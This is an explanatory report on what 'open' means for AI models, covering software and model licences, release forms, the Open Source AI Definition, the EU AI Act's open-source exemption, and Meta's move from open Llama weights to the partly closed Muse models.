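# Does "open" guarantee access to AI models? Licences, model releases and OpenAI's change of structure

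## What a licence permits and what using a model requires

An AI model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Nobody can run the model without them. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download online. Others offer hosted models, keeping the weights on servers that they or a partner control and letting people use the model through an app or an API (an interface by which one program calls another). The word "open" appears in licences, company policies, laws and the name of OpenAI, whose main products are hosted models. Whether a user can rely on the word depends first on what a licence does, and the licences used for AI models come from ordinary software.

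### What a software licence does

Copyright law bars people from copying, altering or distributing someone else's code without permission, which a licence grants. The Blue Oak Council's *Open Software Licensing Primer* describes open licences as letting people do things with software that would otherwise infringe copyright.

*The MIT License*, as published by the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that approves open-source licences, is a short text. It gives anyone who obtains a copy of the software permission, free of charge, to use, change, distribute and sell it. The one condition is that copies keep the copyright notice and the permission notice. The software comes "as is", with no warranty, and its authors accept no liability for what it does. Programmers call the MIT licence and the longer Apache 2.0 licence permissive because their conditions are light.

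Copyleft licences attach heavier conditions than permissive ones. The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* explains that if a program has no copyright, a middleman can improve it and sell the result as proprietary software, whose buyers get none of the original freedom. A permissive licence also allows this. The project's General Public License (GPL) therefore requires anyone who redistributes the program, changed or not, to pass on the same rights. People who receive the compiled version also have a right to the complete source code, according to the Software Freedom Law Center's *Guide to GPL Compliance*. O'Reilly's *Common Open Source Licenses and Their Structure* points out that the heavier conditions generally apply to distribution, so a firm can avoid them by running a modified program on its own server without distributing it. A variant, the Affero GPL, covers this case by requiring public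 services to release their modified source.

Courts enforce these conditions. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, summarised on a Creative Commons page of the same name, a company had put a programmer's code into a commercial product without following the licence. The trial court found no copyright infringement because the licence was so broad. The appeals court disagreed in 2008, treating the terms as conditions that a copyright owner can enforce. Stanford CIS (2008), a law-school centre for internet law, noted that the ruling protects non-financial interests, such as telling later users who created the original.

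The defendant in that case was a user, though, which is typical because the duties in these licences fall on people who receive the work. The MIT licence does not require the developer to publish a next version, keep a download page running, operate a server or supply a computer. Copyleft does not change this. The Software Freedom Law Center describes the GPL as preserving users' freedoms in all future improved versions, and anyone who builds on other people's code is bound by that. But a developer that owns the whole copyright can still release the next version under different terms, or not release one.

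### Why a model is not a program

With ordinary software, the source code is nearly all a user needs. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* uses the Linux kernel as its example. People write the code, other people can read and change it, and anyone can reliably rebuild the working program from it. A model's weights come from training rather than from a person writing them, and even the developer may struggle to repeat the process and get the same result. The weights file contains billions of numbers with no explanation. The value of permission to "modify the work" therefore depends on which parts of the model a user holds.

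*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 components of a model release, down to sample outputs and log files. The main ones fall into six groups.

| Part | What a user can do with it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model, copy it, fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples) | The user depends on someone else's server |
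| Architecture (the layout of the network) | Load the weights correctly; train a new model of the same design | The weights are numbers with no known arrangement |
| Inference code (the software that runs the finished model) | Get answers from the model and repeat the maker's benchmark tests | The user has to write this software |
| Training code | See how the maker trained the model and run the same process on other data | The user can still fine-tune, with other tools |
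| Training data | Look for bias, errors and private material; retrain from scratch | Claims about what went into the model rest on the maker's word |
| Documentation | Learn the intended uses, test results and known faults | The user finds the faults by trial |

An open-weight release is of no use without the items in the first three rows. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) sets the minimum at complete weights, a full description of the architecture, enough code to run the model on any input, and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model processes. White and colleagues hold that roughly these components, with some documentation and open licences on every part, are enough for a person to study, modify and pass on the model. Reproducing the model or checking all of the maker's claims about it also requires the training code and the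 data.

For someone who only wants to use a model, the weights matter far more than any other component. Training code and data can replace them in principle, but only if an organisation can pay for the training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed scientific review, estimates that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The weights are also the part that software licences fit worst. White and colleagues regard them as data, and recommend a data licence instead of MIT or Apache 2.0. They worry that a developer could exploit the poor fit to demand royalties once many people depended on a model, and call this an untested grey area. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that no human directly authors the weights, which strongly suggests that copyright may not cover them. If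 so, a user needs no copyright permission to copy the file, and a developer who wants to restrict its use has to rely on contract law. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, doubt that contract law would help much, because American courts have been sceptical of terms that sit behind a link and that nobody clearly accepted, and because the developer of a downloaded model often cannot see how people use it.

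No court has settled the point, and the Open Source Initiative takes no position on it. The doubt probably matters little under a permissive licence, since the user either has permission or does not need it, and a developer that has permitted everyone to use its model seems unlikely to demand royalties later. The doubt matters more under a licence with restrictions, because those restrictions may be harder to enforce than they appear.

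### The forms of release

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged model releases on a six-level scale from fully closed to fully open, and later scales follow the same idea. The scale in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has seven levels. It puts Google's Flamingo, which outsiders could not use at all, at the closed end. Hosted models come next and offer different kinds of access. The image generator Midjourney v7 was available only through its own interface, Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted requests from other software, and OpenAI's GPT-5 also allowed fine-tuning on OpenAI's servers.

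The report then puts Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 on the same level, "open-weight", regardless of their licences. That makes sense in a study of misuse, because a licence stops few determined criminals. But a company or hospital that means to obey the law needs to know the terms, so weights under restricted and permissive licences count here as different forms of release. The last form is full release, which includes weights, data and code and sets no limits on use. The research collaboration BigScience published all three for its model BLOOM, which is more than most developers do, but the licence restricts what people may use the model for.

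Most of the most-downloaded AI models have permissive licences. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in January 2026. They found permissive licences on 61.4% and custom licences with rules about use on 17.8%. Another 15% had no explicit licence, so users had no stated permission to use them. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) describes the boundary between the terms "open source AI" and "open-weight AI" as unsettled, despite the Open Source Initiative's 2024 Open Source AI Definition.

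### Five questions about access

In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish release from access. A developer releases a model by making it available, but access depends on whether a given person has the hardware, money and skill to use it.

- **May I use it?** The answer lies in the licence or the terms of service, which can exclude certain purposes, companies, countries or ages.
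- **Can I obtain it?** Somebody has to offer the file for download, or accept the user's account.
- **Can I run it?** The maker of a hosted model supplies the machines. A person who downloads a model has to find them, and for the largest models in early 2025 that meant hundreds of thousands of dollars of equipment, or renting it.
- **Can I study and change it?** Makers of hosted models may offer fine-tuning, but some research on a model's inner workings requires the weights themselves.
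- **Can it be taken away?** This covers withdrawal and also silent replacement, where the name stays and the model behind it changes.

| Form of release | May I use it? | Can I obtain it? | Can I run it? | Can I study and change it? | Can it be taken away? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased | No | No | No | No | There is nothing to lose |
| Hosted | On the maker's terms | Only as a service | Yes, on the maker's machines | From outside, plus any fine-tuning on offer | Yes |
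| Weights, restricted licence | If the user and purpose qualify | Yes | With suitable hardware | Yes, within the licence | The file, no; the permission, perhaps |
| Weights, permissive licence | For nearly anything | Yes | With suitable hardware | Yes, usually without data or training code | Not from anyone who has a copy |
| Full release | For nearly anything | Yes | With suitable hardware | Yes, including retraining | Not from anyone who has a copy |

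Most of the answers improve further down the table, but the one about running the model does not. A hosted model is the easiest to run, and many people can't run any other kind.

The last column depends on the fact that a developer cannot withdraw copies of a model that people have already saved. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open-weight release one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Hugging Face can delete its copy, which would stop many casual users but not people who have already saved the model. The paper treats this irreversibility as a danger, because a developer cannot recall a harmful model either. For a user who depends on the model, it is the strongest protection available, and it would hold even if the licence turned out to be void.

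### A hospital chooses a model

Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft discharge letters from doctors' notes.

With a hosted model, the hospital could start within days of signing a contract, with no special hardware and hardly any new staff. However, the notes would leave the hospital's own computers, and Solaiman and colleagues list leaks of sensitive inputs among the risks of APIs. They also warn that models behind an API can change without notice. A careful hospital would test the model on several hundred old cases before trusting it with new ones, but after a change it would be relying on tests of a model it no longer uses. In a well-drafted contract, the supplier can promise a fixed version, a notice period and a minimum level of service for as long as the contract lasts, whereas an MIT licence creates no such duties.

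Before the hospital uses a downloaded model, its lawyers read the licence. This takes a few minutes if the licence is permissive, but if it is restricted they must also check that it allows clinical use. The hospital then saves the weights and the inference code, buys machines and finds someone to maintain them. Patient notes stay in the building, and the model stays the same unless the hospital changes it. The hospital can fine-tune the model on its own past letters, but should then repeat its tests, because Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. The hospital must also install any corrections itself. If a letter contains an invented dose, the "as is" clause is likely to leave the hospital with little claim against the model's maker.

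A fuller release would also let the hospital train its own version of the model, which it cannot do with the weights alone. The Open Source Initiative imagines a developer that cannot share its medical training data but describes it in detail, so that a hospital can build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' data. If the developer also released the training code, the hospital could then train a model on that dataset.

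As a compromise, the hospital can run the downloaded weights on rented cloud machines. The notes leave the building again, but if the cloud company raises its prices or closes the account, the hospital can take the weights elsewhere.

A small clinic with no engineers should probably choose the hosted service. A large hospital has a strong reason to want the weights if it may have to show, two years from now, exactly which system it approved. But downloading the weights secures only that model, and whether the hospital can download a better one next year depends on what the developer publishes.

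### Nonprofits and public benefit corporations

A licence for one model does not cover the next, so people who want some assurance about future models look to the developer. A few developers have written a public purpose into their founding documents.

A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders to pay. It may sell products and earn a surplus, but it must use its money and property for the purpose in its charter. In the United States, its directors and the state attorney general are the main enforcers of that purpose. Members of the public generally cannot sue to enforce it, and donors can do so only in limited circumstances.

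A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company. Under the Delaware Code's subchapter *Public Benefit Corporations*, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Only stockholders can sue to enforce this duty, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

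OpenAI began as a nonprofit and now runs its business through a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit controls. Ordinary users of its models have no right to enforce the purpose of either organisation.

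## How the Open Source AI Definition and EU law decide which models count as open

The Open Source Initiative has maintained a definition of open-source software since the late 1990s. The definition requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for changing the program, a requirement that had no obvious meaning for AI. Without this rule, a developer could attach an open licence to a compiled program that no outsider could sensibly edit.

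The preferred form for modifying a model depends on the change, since fine-tuning needs little beyond the weights, while retraining needs the training code and data. The Open Source Initiative recalls that nobody had a clear answer when it started work on the question. More than 100 people from 27 countries helped draft the Open Source AI Definition, according to the Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), and the board approved version 1.0 in October 2024.

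### What version 1.0 requires

Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, anyone must be free to use an open source AI system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it for any purpose, and share it with or without changes. To make these four freedoms usable, the developer must also supply the preferred form for modification, which consists of data information, code and parameters.

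Data information means a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. It covers the source and contents of all the data, including any that the developer cannot share, and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list all training data that is publicly available or that third parties supply, even for a fee, and say where to get it.

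The Open Source AI Definition requires developers to release the complete code under licences approved by the Open Source Initiative. This includes the programs that filtered the data, the training code with its settings, and the inference code.

Parameters, meaning the weights and other configuration settings, need only come under approved "terms". The drafters avoided the word "licence" here because it is unclear whether copyright covers weights. They still want the weights to come with an explicit statement that everyone may use them freely. Copyleft conditions are acceptable for every part.

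The same requirements apply whether a developer describes a release as an open source system or as "open source weights". Weights released alone under an MIT licence therefore do not qualify, which excludes many models with permissive licences.

### Which models passed

During drafting, volunteers tested the definition on existing models. Five passed: Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Amber and CrystalCoder from the LLM360 project, and Google's T5. BLOOM, Starcoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different legal terms. Meta's Llama 2, X's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed.

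Mixtral is the clearest example of why a permissive licence is not enough for a model to count as open. Mistral released it under Apache 2.0 but did not publish the training code or an adequate description of the data. Meta withheld the same materials for Llama 2, and the model's licence also restricts who may use it and for what.

The Open Source Initiative describes these results as a learning exercise, not as certificates. It approves legal documents but does not review individual AI systems, so no official list of compliant models exists and developers can declare their own models compliant. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a Harvard guest lecture, grouped models in much the same way. He put Pythia, OLMo, Hugging Face's SmolLM and the community project Marin in the group that publishes data and code along with the weights, and Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM in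 the weights-only group. He placed Nvidia's Nemotron models in between because Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of their training data.

### Is a description of the data enough?

The oldest complaint about version 1.0 is that a developer can satisfy it without publishing the training data. Sam Johnston of the Open Source Alliance, a rival group, wrote in the announcement of its *Open Weight Definition (OWD)* that "for AI, the data is the source." A description of the data is also hard to check. If a developer reports that it filtered out medical records, an outsider without the dataset cannot search for any that remain.

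The drafters' first reply is that data does not have the same role in a model as source code has in a program. People often modify a trained model without using the original data, and the volunteers who analysed existing systems ranked the training and data-processing code above the data for that purpose. This seems right for fine-tuning, but the argument is much weaker for studying a model, which is also one of the four freedoms.

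The legal argument against requiring open training data is better. Patients may consent to a hospital training a model on their scans without consenting to publication. EU copyright law lets developers mine copyrighted text for training but gives them no right to redistribute it. Rules also differ between countries, and Open Source Initiative staff give the example of Italy's state copyright on Michelangelo's *David*. Under a strict open-data rule, one protected item in an enormous dataset could disqualify a model. The Initiative also argues that such a rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche while proprietary developers kept training on everything else.

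All of that justifies withholding only data that a developer cannot lawfully publish. The Initiative's own documents differ on data that a developer could publish but would rather not. Its answers to frequently asked questions include all legally shareable data in the preferred form, and state that openly licensed data "must be shared". The definition requires only a list of public data and where to find it. The difference matters because web pages disappear, and a list of dead links is little use to someone who wants to rebuild the model.

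Companies, by contrast, tend to object that the definition is too restrictive. The Joomla Community Magazine, published by an open-source web project, recorded this complaint, which is based on the fact that no major commercial release meets the definition. The Initiative answers that open source is a threshold, which a system either reaches or doesn't. Linux and BSD, two families of operating systems, both qualify despite having very different licences. The Initiative's staff also point to OLMo, which Ai2 trained entirely on open datasets, as evidence that developers can meet the standard. OLMo shows that a research institute can meet it, but not that a company worried about competitors and copyright suits would choose to, and so far no large company has.

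Some critics would drop the definition altogether. FOSS Force (2025), a news site for open-source software, went back to two of them a year after the release and found that neither had changed their mind. Amanda Brock, who runs the British industry body OpenUK, wants separate definitions for software, data and models, and avoids the phrase "open source AI" wherever she can. Bruce Perens thinks the original software definition, which he wrote, already works for AI. He also argued that if a system remembers its conversations, every user becomes a contributor, and their private chats would have to be public for the system to count as open. His concern is fair for a chatbot service with a memory, but it doesn't apply to downloaded weights, which do not change when people talk to the model.

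### Revisions and rival labels, 2025 and 2026

The Initiative presented version 1.0 as a start. According to the Joomla Community Magazine's report of its roadmap, it set aside 2025 for collecting problems and promised an updated definition by the last quarter of 2026. The programme entry for a conference talk, All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025), mentions recommendations to the board for a new version. On 10 November 2026, the Open Source Initiative announced in *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) that it had held the first of a series of meetings about the definition's future. Its website still listed version 1.0 on 1 December, when the Open Source Initiative published *ATO 2026* (2026), so the update will probably be late.

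Other bodies have proposed their own vocabulary. The Open Source Alliance based its draft Open Weight Definition on the old software definition, and meant it for vendors who want an open label but will not or cannot supply the data. The Open Source Initiative has not conceded to them, as the title of its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) shows.

In May 2026, digital ministers of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, approved a "Vision on AI openness" after a three-month partnership with the Initiative. The G7 text treats openness as a spectrum, whereas the Initiative insists on a threshold. According to the analyst firm RedMonk, the text sorts models into four tiers and describes the meaning of "open source AI" as contested. The ministers were stricter than version 1.0 on training data. The Open Source Initiative (2026) reports that they accept withheld data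 only where publication is legally or technically impossible, so a developer that merely preferred secrecy would not qualify. They also reserved "open weights" for models under an open source licence, and called models under proprietary terms "weights available".

The G7 Vision advises anyone who describes an AI as open to state which components are available and under what restrictions. This minimum rule for labels may be the most useful part of the Vision. A buyer can act on that information without taking a side in the argument about data. But the Vision is a shared vocabulary that governments encourage each other to use, and it puts no duty on developers.

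### The exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and exempts models released under a "free and open-source licence" from some duties. Lawmakers adopted the Act in June 2024, four months before the Open Source Initiative finished its definition, and wrote their own test of openness. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, issued on 18 July 2025, explain how the Commission interprets that test. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission enforces these rules and will follow its own guidelines when it does.

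To qualify, a developer must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. It must also publish the weights, information about the architecture, and information about usage, such as the model's capabilities, its limitations and what a firm needs to build it into a product. It does not have to publish the training code or training data to qualify.

A developer that qualifies escapes three duties:

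- keeping technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation, ready for regulators who ask for it;
- preparing documentation for companies that build the model into their own systems;
- appointing a representative in the EU, if the developer is based outside it.

The developer still has two duties. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rightsholders who have opted out of data mining, and it must publish a summary of the training content. The Commission's reason is that an open licence on a model does not necessarily reveal much about the data behind it. The Initiative's critics have made a similar argument.

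Oddly, a company that builds on an exempt open model is not entitled to the integration documents that the maker of a closed model must give to companies that build on it. The company building on the open model has the weights, but must otherwise rely on what the developer publishes for everyone.

Models with "systemic risk" get no exemption, even if their weights are released under an open licence. The Act presumes such risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs), and the Commission can add other models to the category. Their developers must meet all the ordinary duties and also evaluate safety, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Commission treats 10²³ operations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, so the exemption mainly helps models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations.

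### Restricted and paid releases

Under the guidelines, a licence fails the EU's test if it permits only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, requires a separate commercial licence for certain purposes, or requires a further licence once a product passes a set number of users. The Llama licences contain such a user threshold, so they fail the EU's test as well as the Initiative's.

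EU law is more lenient about safety restrictions. A developer may exclude uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the limits are proportionate and do not unfairly target particular users. The developer may also verify users before they download the model, if the checks do not unfairly discriminate, for instance by country of origin. The Open Source AI Definition makes no such exceptions, because it requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose.

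The Commission considers more than the download price when deciding whether a model is free. It counts a model as paid if academics get it free but businesses do not, or if users must buy support to access it. A model available only on the developer's own site also counts as paid if the site charges users or shows paid advertisements. So does a model whose developer collects users' personal data, unless the developer uses the data only to keep the model secure. Developers may still sell optional support, or a premium version with extra features, alongside a free model.

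| | Open Source AI Definition | EU exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Required | Required |
| Training code | Required | Not required |
| Training data | Detailed description and lists of sources | Public summary, which closed models owe too |
| Limits on use | None | Proportionate safety limits only |
| Charging for the model | No explicit rule | Not allowed |
| Very large models | Same test | No exemption |
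| Who decides | Nobody certifies models | The Commission, and finally the EU's court |

A mid-sized model released free under an MIT licence, with weights and good usage notes but no training code, would count as open source under EU law but not under the Initiative's definition. The Initiative would also exclude BLOOM because its licence forbids certain uses, but the Commission might accept those limits if it found them proportionate.

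Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for neglecting their duties under the Act. A company that calls a restricted model "open source" in its advertising does not breach this part of the Act if it files all the ordinary paperwork.

### Who can stop misuse of the words

"Openwashing" is critics' term for describing a product as open source when its terms or missing parts mean it is not. The Open Source Initiative gave combating it as one of its reasons for writing a definition. Perens told FOSS Force that a year later the problem was still openwashing, and that most AI vendors, especially Meta, had not accepted the Initiative as an authority. The Initiative's staff reported in 2025 that many people use "open source AI" for releases that include only the weights.

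The Open Source Initiative has no trademark on the phrase "open source", which would let it object in court to how others use it. It applied for one in the 1990s and let the application lapse. The Initiative's page *Open Source Certification* (2007) preserves the explanation from June 1999, which was that the US trademark office would almost certainly have refused the application because "open source" describes a kind of software. The Initiative concluded that it would have to "rely on market pressure" instead. It does own trademarks on its name, its logo and the phrase "OSI Approved Open Source License", and can act against a company that falsely claims that approval. Mitchell (2020), an American lawyer who surveyed the trademark registers in *Open Source Property*, found no registration for "open source" alone in the United States and saw none in Europe.

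That leaves false advertising law, where people often cite a dispute over database software. Neo4j released its database under the Affero GPL and in 2018 added the Commons Clause, which restricts commercial use. The firm PureThink and its associates then promoted ONgDB, a version without the clause, as a "free and open source" replacement. Neo4j sued, and a trial court ordered them to stop promoting it that way while the case went on.

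The Ninth Circuit's *Neo4j, Inc. v. Purethink, LLC* (2022) upheld that order and held the "free and open-source" claim to be literally false. The Affero GPL lets users remove "further restrictions", but the court read this narrowly, as covering restrictions added by later licensees and not those added by the original owner. PureThink's side therefore had no right to offer the software without the clause.

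The Open Source Initiative's *Court affirms it's false advertising to claim software is Open Source* celebrated the ruling in Neo4j v. PureThink as confirmation that nobody may apply the term to software without an open source licence. Mitchell (2022), in *The Open Source Initiative Did Not Win Neo4j v. PureThink*, disagreed sharply. Neither court mentioned the Initiative or defined "open source". The two sides had agreed that the truth of PureThink's advertising claim depended on whether it could remove the clause Neo4j had added to the licence, so the judges decided only that question. The trial court even described Neo4j's version with the added clause as an open source release, contradicting the Initiative's position.

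Mitchell has the stronger argument. The appeals court also marked its decision as non-precedential, and by January 2025 the question of whether users may remove added restrictions was before the same court again. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a software-rights charity, argued for users in *SFC Files Amicus Brief in Support of Users' Rights under AGPLv3§7* (2025). If users may remove such a clause, the reason for calling PureThink's claim false no longer holds.

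The case does show that a court can treat "open source" as a factual claim and forbid it when it is false. Applying this to AI would be harder. The federal statute that Neo4j used protects businesses against commercial harm, so a rival developer might sue under it but a misled user could not. The rival would have to prove what the words mean when applied to a model, and the defendant could cite a document in which seven governments call that meaning contested.

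### What neither test asks

The Initiative's test checks that people have the materials and permissions to rebuild and change a model, and the Commission's checks that they can get it free and on fair terms. Neither requires the developer to keep the files online for any set period. If a developer takes down its download page after a year, a newcomer has to find someone else's copy. The Commission can also ask a developer to recall a model from the market, which could make it harder to get.

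Neither the guidelines nor the Initiative's definition takes account of the cost of running or training a model, either. "Free" in the guidelines means only that the developer charges nothing for the model, however much the hardware to run it costs. The Initiative's standard of a "substantially equivalent" system covers whether a skilled person has enough information to build one, but not who would pay for the training.

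Like a licence, the tests in the Open Source AI Definition and EU law apply to one release at a time, so a model still counts as open even if its developer offers the next one only through an API.

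## Meta's Llama and Muse models: open weights as a company policy that can change

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had published the weights of its Llama models since 2023, but in April 2026 it offered their successor, Muse Spark, only as a hosted model. By October it had published weights for a version of Muse Spark under a new licence. People who had downloaded Llama kept their copies throughout, and the licence for each version determines what they may do with it.

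### What the Llama licences allow

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets people use, copy, modify and redistribute the model worldwide without paying royalties, and they own any modifications they make. It also contains restrictions that the MIT and Apache licences lack, which is why Llama fails both the Open Source Initiative's test and the EU's. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta doesn't answer yes or no to the question of whether Llama models are open source, but says they come under "a bespoke commercial license".

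The best-known restriction applies to very large companies. If a company and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the month before Llama 3.2 came out, it must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse at its discretion. Meta counts users of all the company's products, including hardware, so a phone maker with 800 million customers is over the limit even if it has never sold an AI product. The limit does not apply to anyone who receives Llama inside a finished product, so the phone maker could still buy a helpdesk tool built on Llama.

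Because the licence fixes the date of the count, a start-up that had five million users in August 2024 can grow past 700 million and keep using Llama 3.2. It would face a new count if it wanted to use a later version. In practice the clause mostly affects a few of Meta's direct competitors.

The licence also controls names. A firm that ships a product containing Llama 3.2 must include a copy of the licence and prominently display the words "Built with Llama". Meta would accept a mention in the first few sentences of an "about" page, but not one in a footnote or on the last page of a four-page article. The naming rule also covers new models trained on Llama's output. If a university lab uses Llama to write a million practice questions, trains a new model on them and publishes it, the model's name must begin with "Llama", even if it contains none of Llama's weights. The licences for Llama 2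 and Llama 3 did not let the lab train a new model this way, but Meta lifted that ban with Llama 3.1.

Each licence comes with an acceptable use policy. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) bans a long list of activities, many of them already illegal, such as fraud and writing malware. It also bans some lawful work, including military uses and the operation of critical infrastructure. Meta's FAQ gives the example of an electric company that wants to use Llama to help manage the city of Burlington's grid. The policy prohibits this, but the company could presumably use Llama to answer customers' emails, because Meta objects only to uses connected with running the infrastructure.

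The hospital that wants help with discharge letters is a harder case. The policy forbids unlicensed medical practice and processing health information without a legal right to it, but neither rule should stop a licensed hospital. The policy also forbids using the models to operate critical infrastructure. Some governments class large hospitals as critical infrastructure, so the hospital's lawyers would have to decide whether writing discharge letters is part of operating one.

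The hospital's location also matters. Since Llama 3.2, Meta has withheld the licence for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people who live in the EU and companies based there. A private hospital in Munich is therefore not allowed to run one to read scanned referral letters, although it may use a finished product that contains one. According to Meta's examples, an American company's staff in Munich may build products with the model, and the company may sell them across the EU, but the staff may not use the model for personal projects.

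The exclusion does not apply to text-only models. When the Hugging Face user ptrdvn asked about the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, Meta replied that the model was text only. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* reports that Meta also had Hugging Face block downloads of the multimodal Llama 3.2 models from the EU. Both of the models that Meta released as Llama 4 accept images, so EU companies were excluded from the whole release.

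### How a user can lose the licence

Meta may cancel a user's Llama 3.2 licence only if the user breaks a term, and the user must then delete the model. The licence also ends if the user sues Meta or anyone else, claiming that Llama or its output infringes the user's own intellectual property. For example, a newspaper that uses Llama to search its archive would lose its licence on the day it filed such a suit.

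The acceptable-use policy is a less secure part of the terms. The licence incorporates the policy through a web address, and the Llama 4 policy sends readers to a similar address for "the most recent copy". Neither document settles whether a later revision would bind someone who had already downloaded the model. A careful company would save a dated copy of the policy with the weights.

The licence may be hard to enforce. Meta says in its FAQ that it cannot see the inputs or outputs of a downloaded model, so it would usually learn of a breach only if someone reported it. It is also uncertain whether copyright covers model weights. A hobbyist who forgets to write "Built with Llama" probably runs very little risk, but a hospital or a listed company would be unwise to count on the licence going unenforced.

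### Zuckerberg's case for openness in 2024

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the policy in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay published in July 2024 alongside Llama 3.1. He argued partly from the public interest, writing in a passage reproduced in LWN's *Zuckerberg* that open source would spread the benefits of AI widely and keep power from being "concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". He also expected open models to be safer. Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay* includes two of his arguments for this: that more people can scrutinise an open model, and that if everyone has similar models, governments with more computing power can keep bad actors in check.

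Zuckerberg also gave business reasons for releasing Llama. TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'* reports his view that Meta needs the best technology for its services, without "locking into a competitor's closed ecosystem". He added that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue, because selling access to models was not its business. Slashdot's *What Is the Future of Open Source AI?* quotes his forecast that Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry starting the next year.

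Meta's commercial reasons for releasing Llama's weights depended on circumstances. If Meta started selling access to its models, free weights would compete with its own product. If Llama fell behind other models, fewer developers would build on it, so Meta would gain less from giving it away.

Llama did fall behind. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*, Llama 4's test results disappointed people when Meta released it in April 2025, and insiders accused the company of manipulating benchmarks. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that the risks of very capable AI meant Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, Bloomberg, 2026) describes a commercial change over the same period, in which Meta hired a new research team, formed Meta Superintelligence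 Labs, and gave priority to models it could keep proprietary and charge for.

### From Muse Spark to Muse Spark Open

| Date | Model | Weights published? | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Yes | Llama licence, with the EU exclusion |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | No | Meta's own website and app |
| August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Not at first | Paid service |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
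| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | No | For Meta's personal agent app |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open, a version of Muse Spark 1.2 | Yes | Muse Model License |

The Decoder reports that Muse Spark scored 52 on an index of benchmarks compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 18 for the better of the two Llama 4 models. Anyone with access to Meta's website or app could use the model there. But companies that had built products on Llama could not download Muse Spark, and most could not pay to use it either, because Meta at first opened the API only to selected users.

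Meta said from the start that it would release the weights of some later models. Alexandr Wang, who runs its AI work, mentioned plans to open future versions, and Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg promised new open source models in the Muse family. In the meantime Meta had begun selling access to its models, a business Zuckerberg once said it was not in. By early August it was charging software developers $1.25 per million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) of input to Muse Spark 1.2 and $4.25 per million of output, according to Gizchina's *Meta's Muse Code launches at 20x price cut* (2026). It also offered a much cheaper "Contributor" rate.

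On 10 August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters. Davison (2026) reports in *Meta launches open AI model* that it is small enough for a computer with one consumer graphics card. Its Apache 2.0 licence has no user threshold, no rule about how others name their models and no EU exclusion, so a hospital in Munich may use it as freely as an American one. Meta trained Glimmer by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, identifies the larger model as the proprietary Muse Spark.

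The same day, Meta promised to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, which Nolan described as its most advanced model on the market. Axios's *Zuckerberg* (2026) and Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) both reported that Meta planned the release for the coming weeks, but neither gave a date or a licence.

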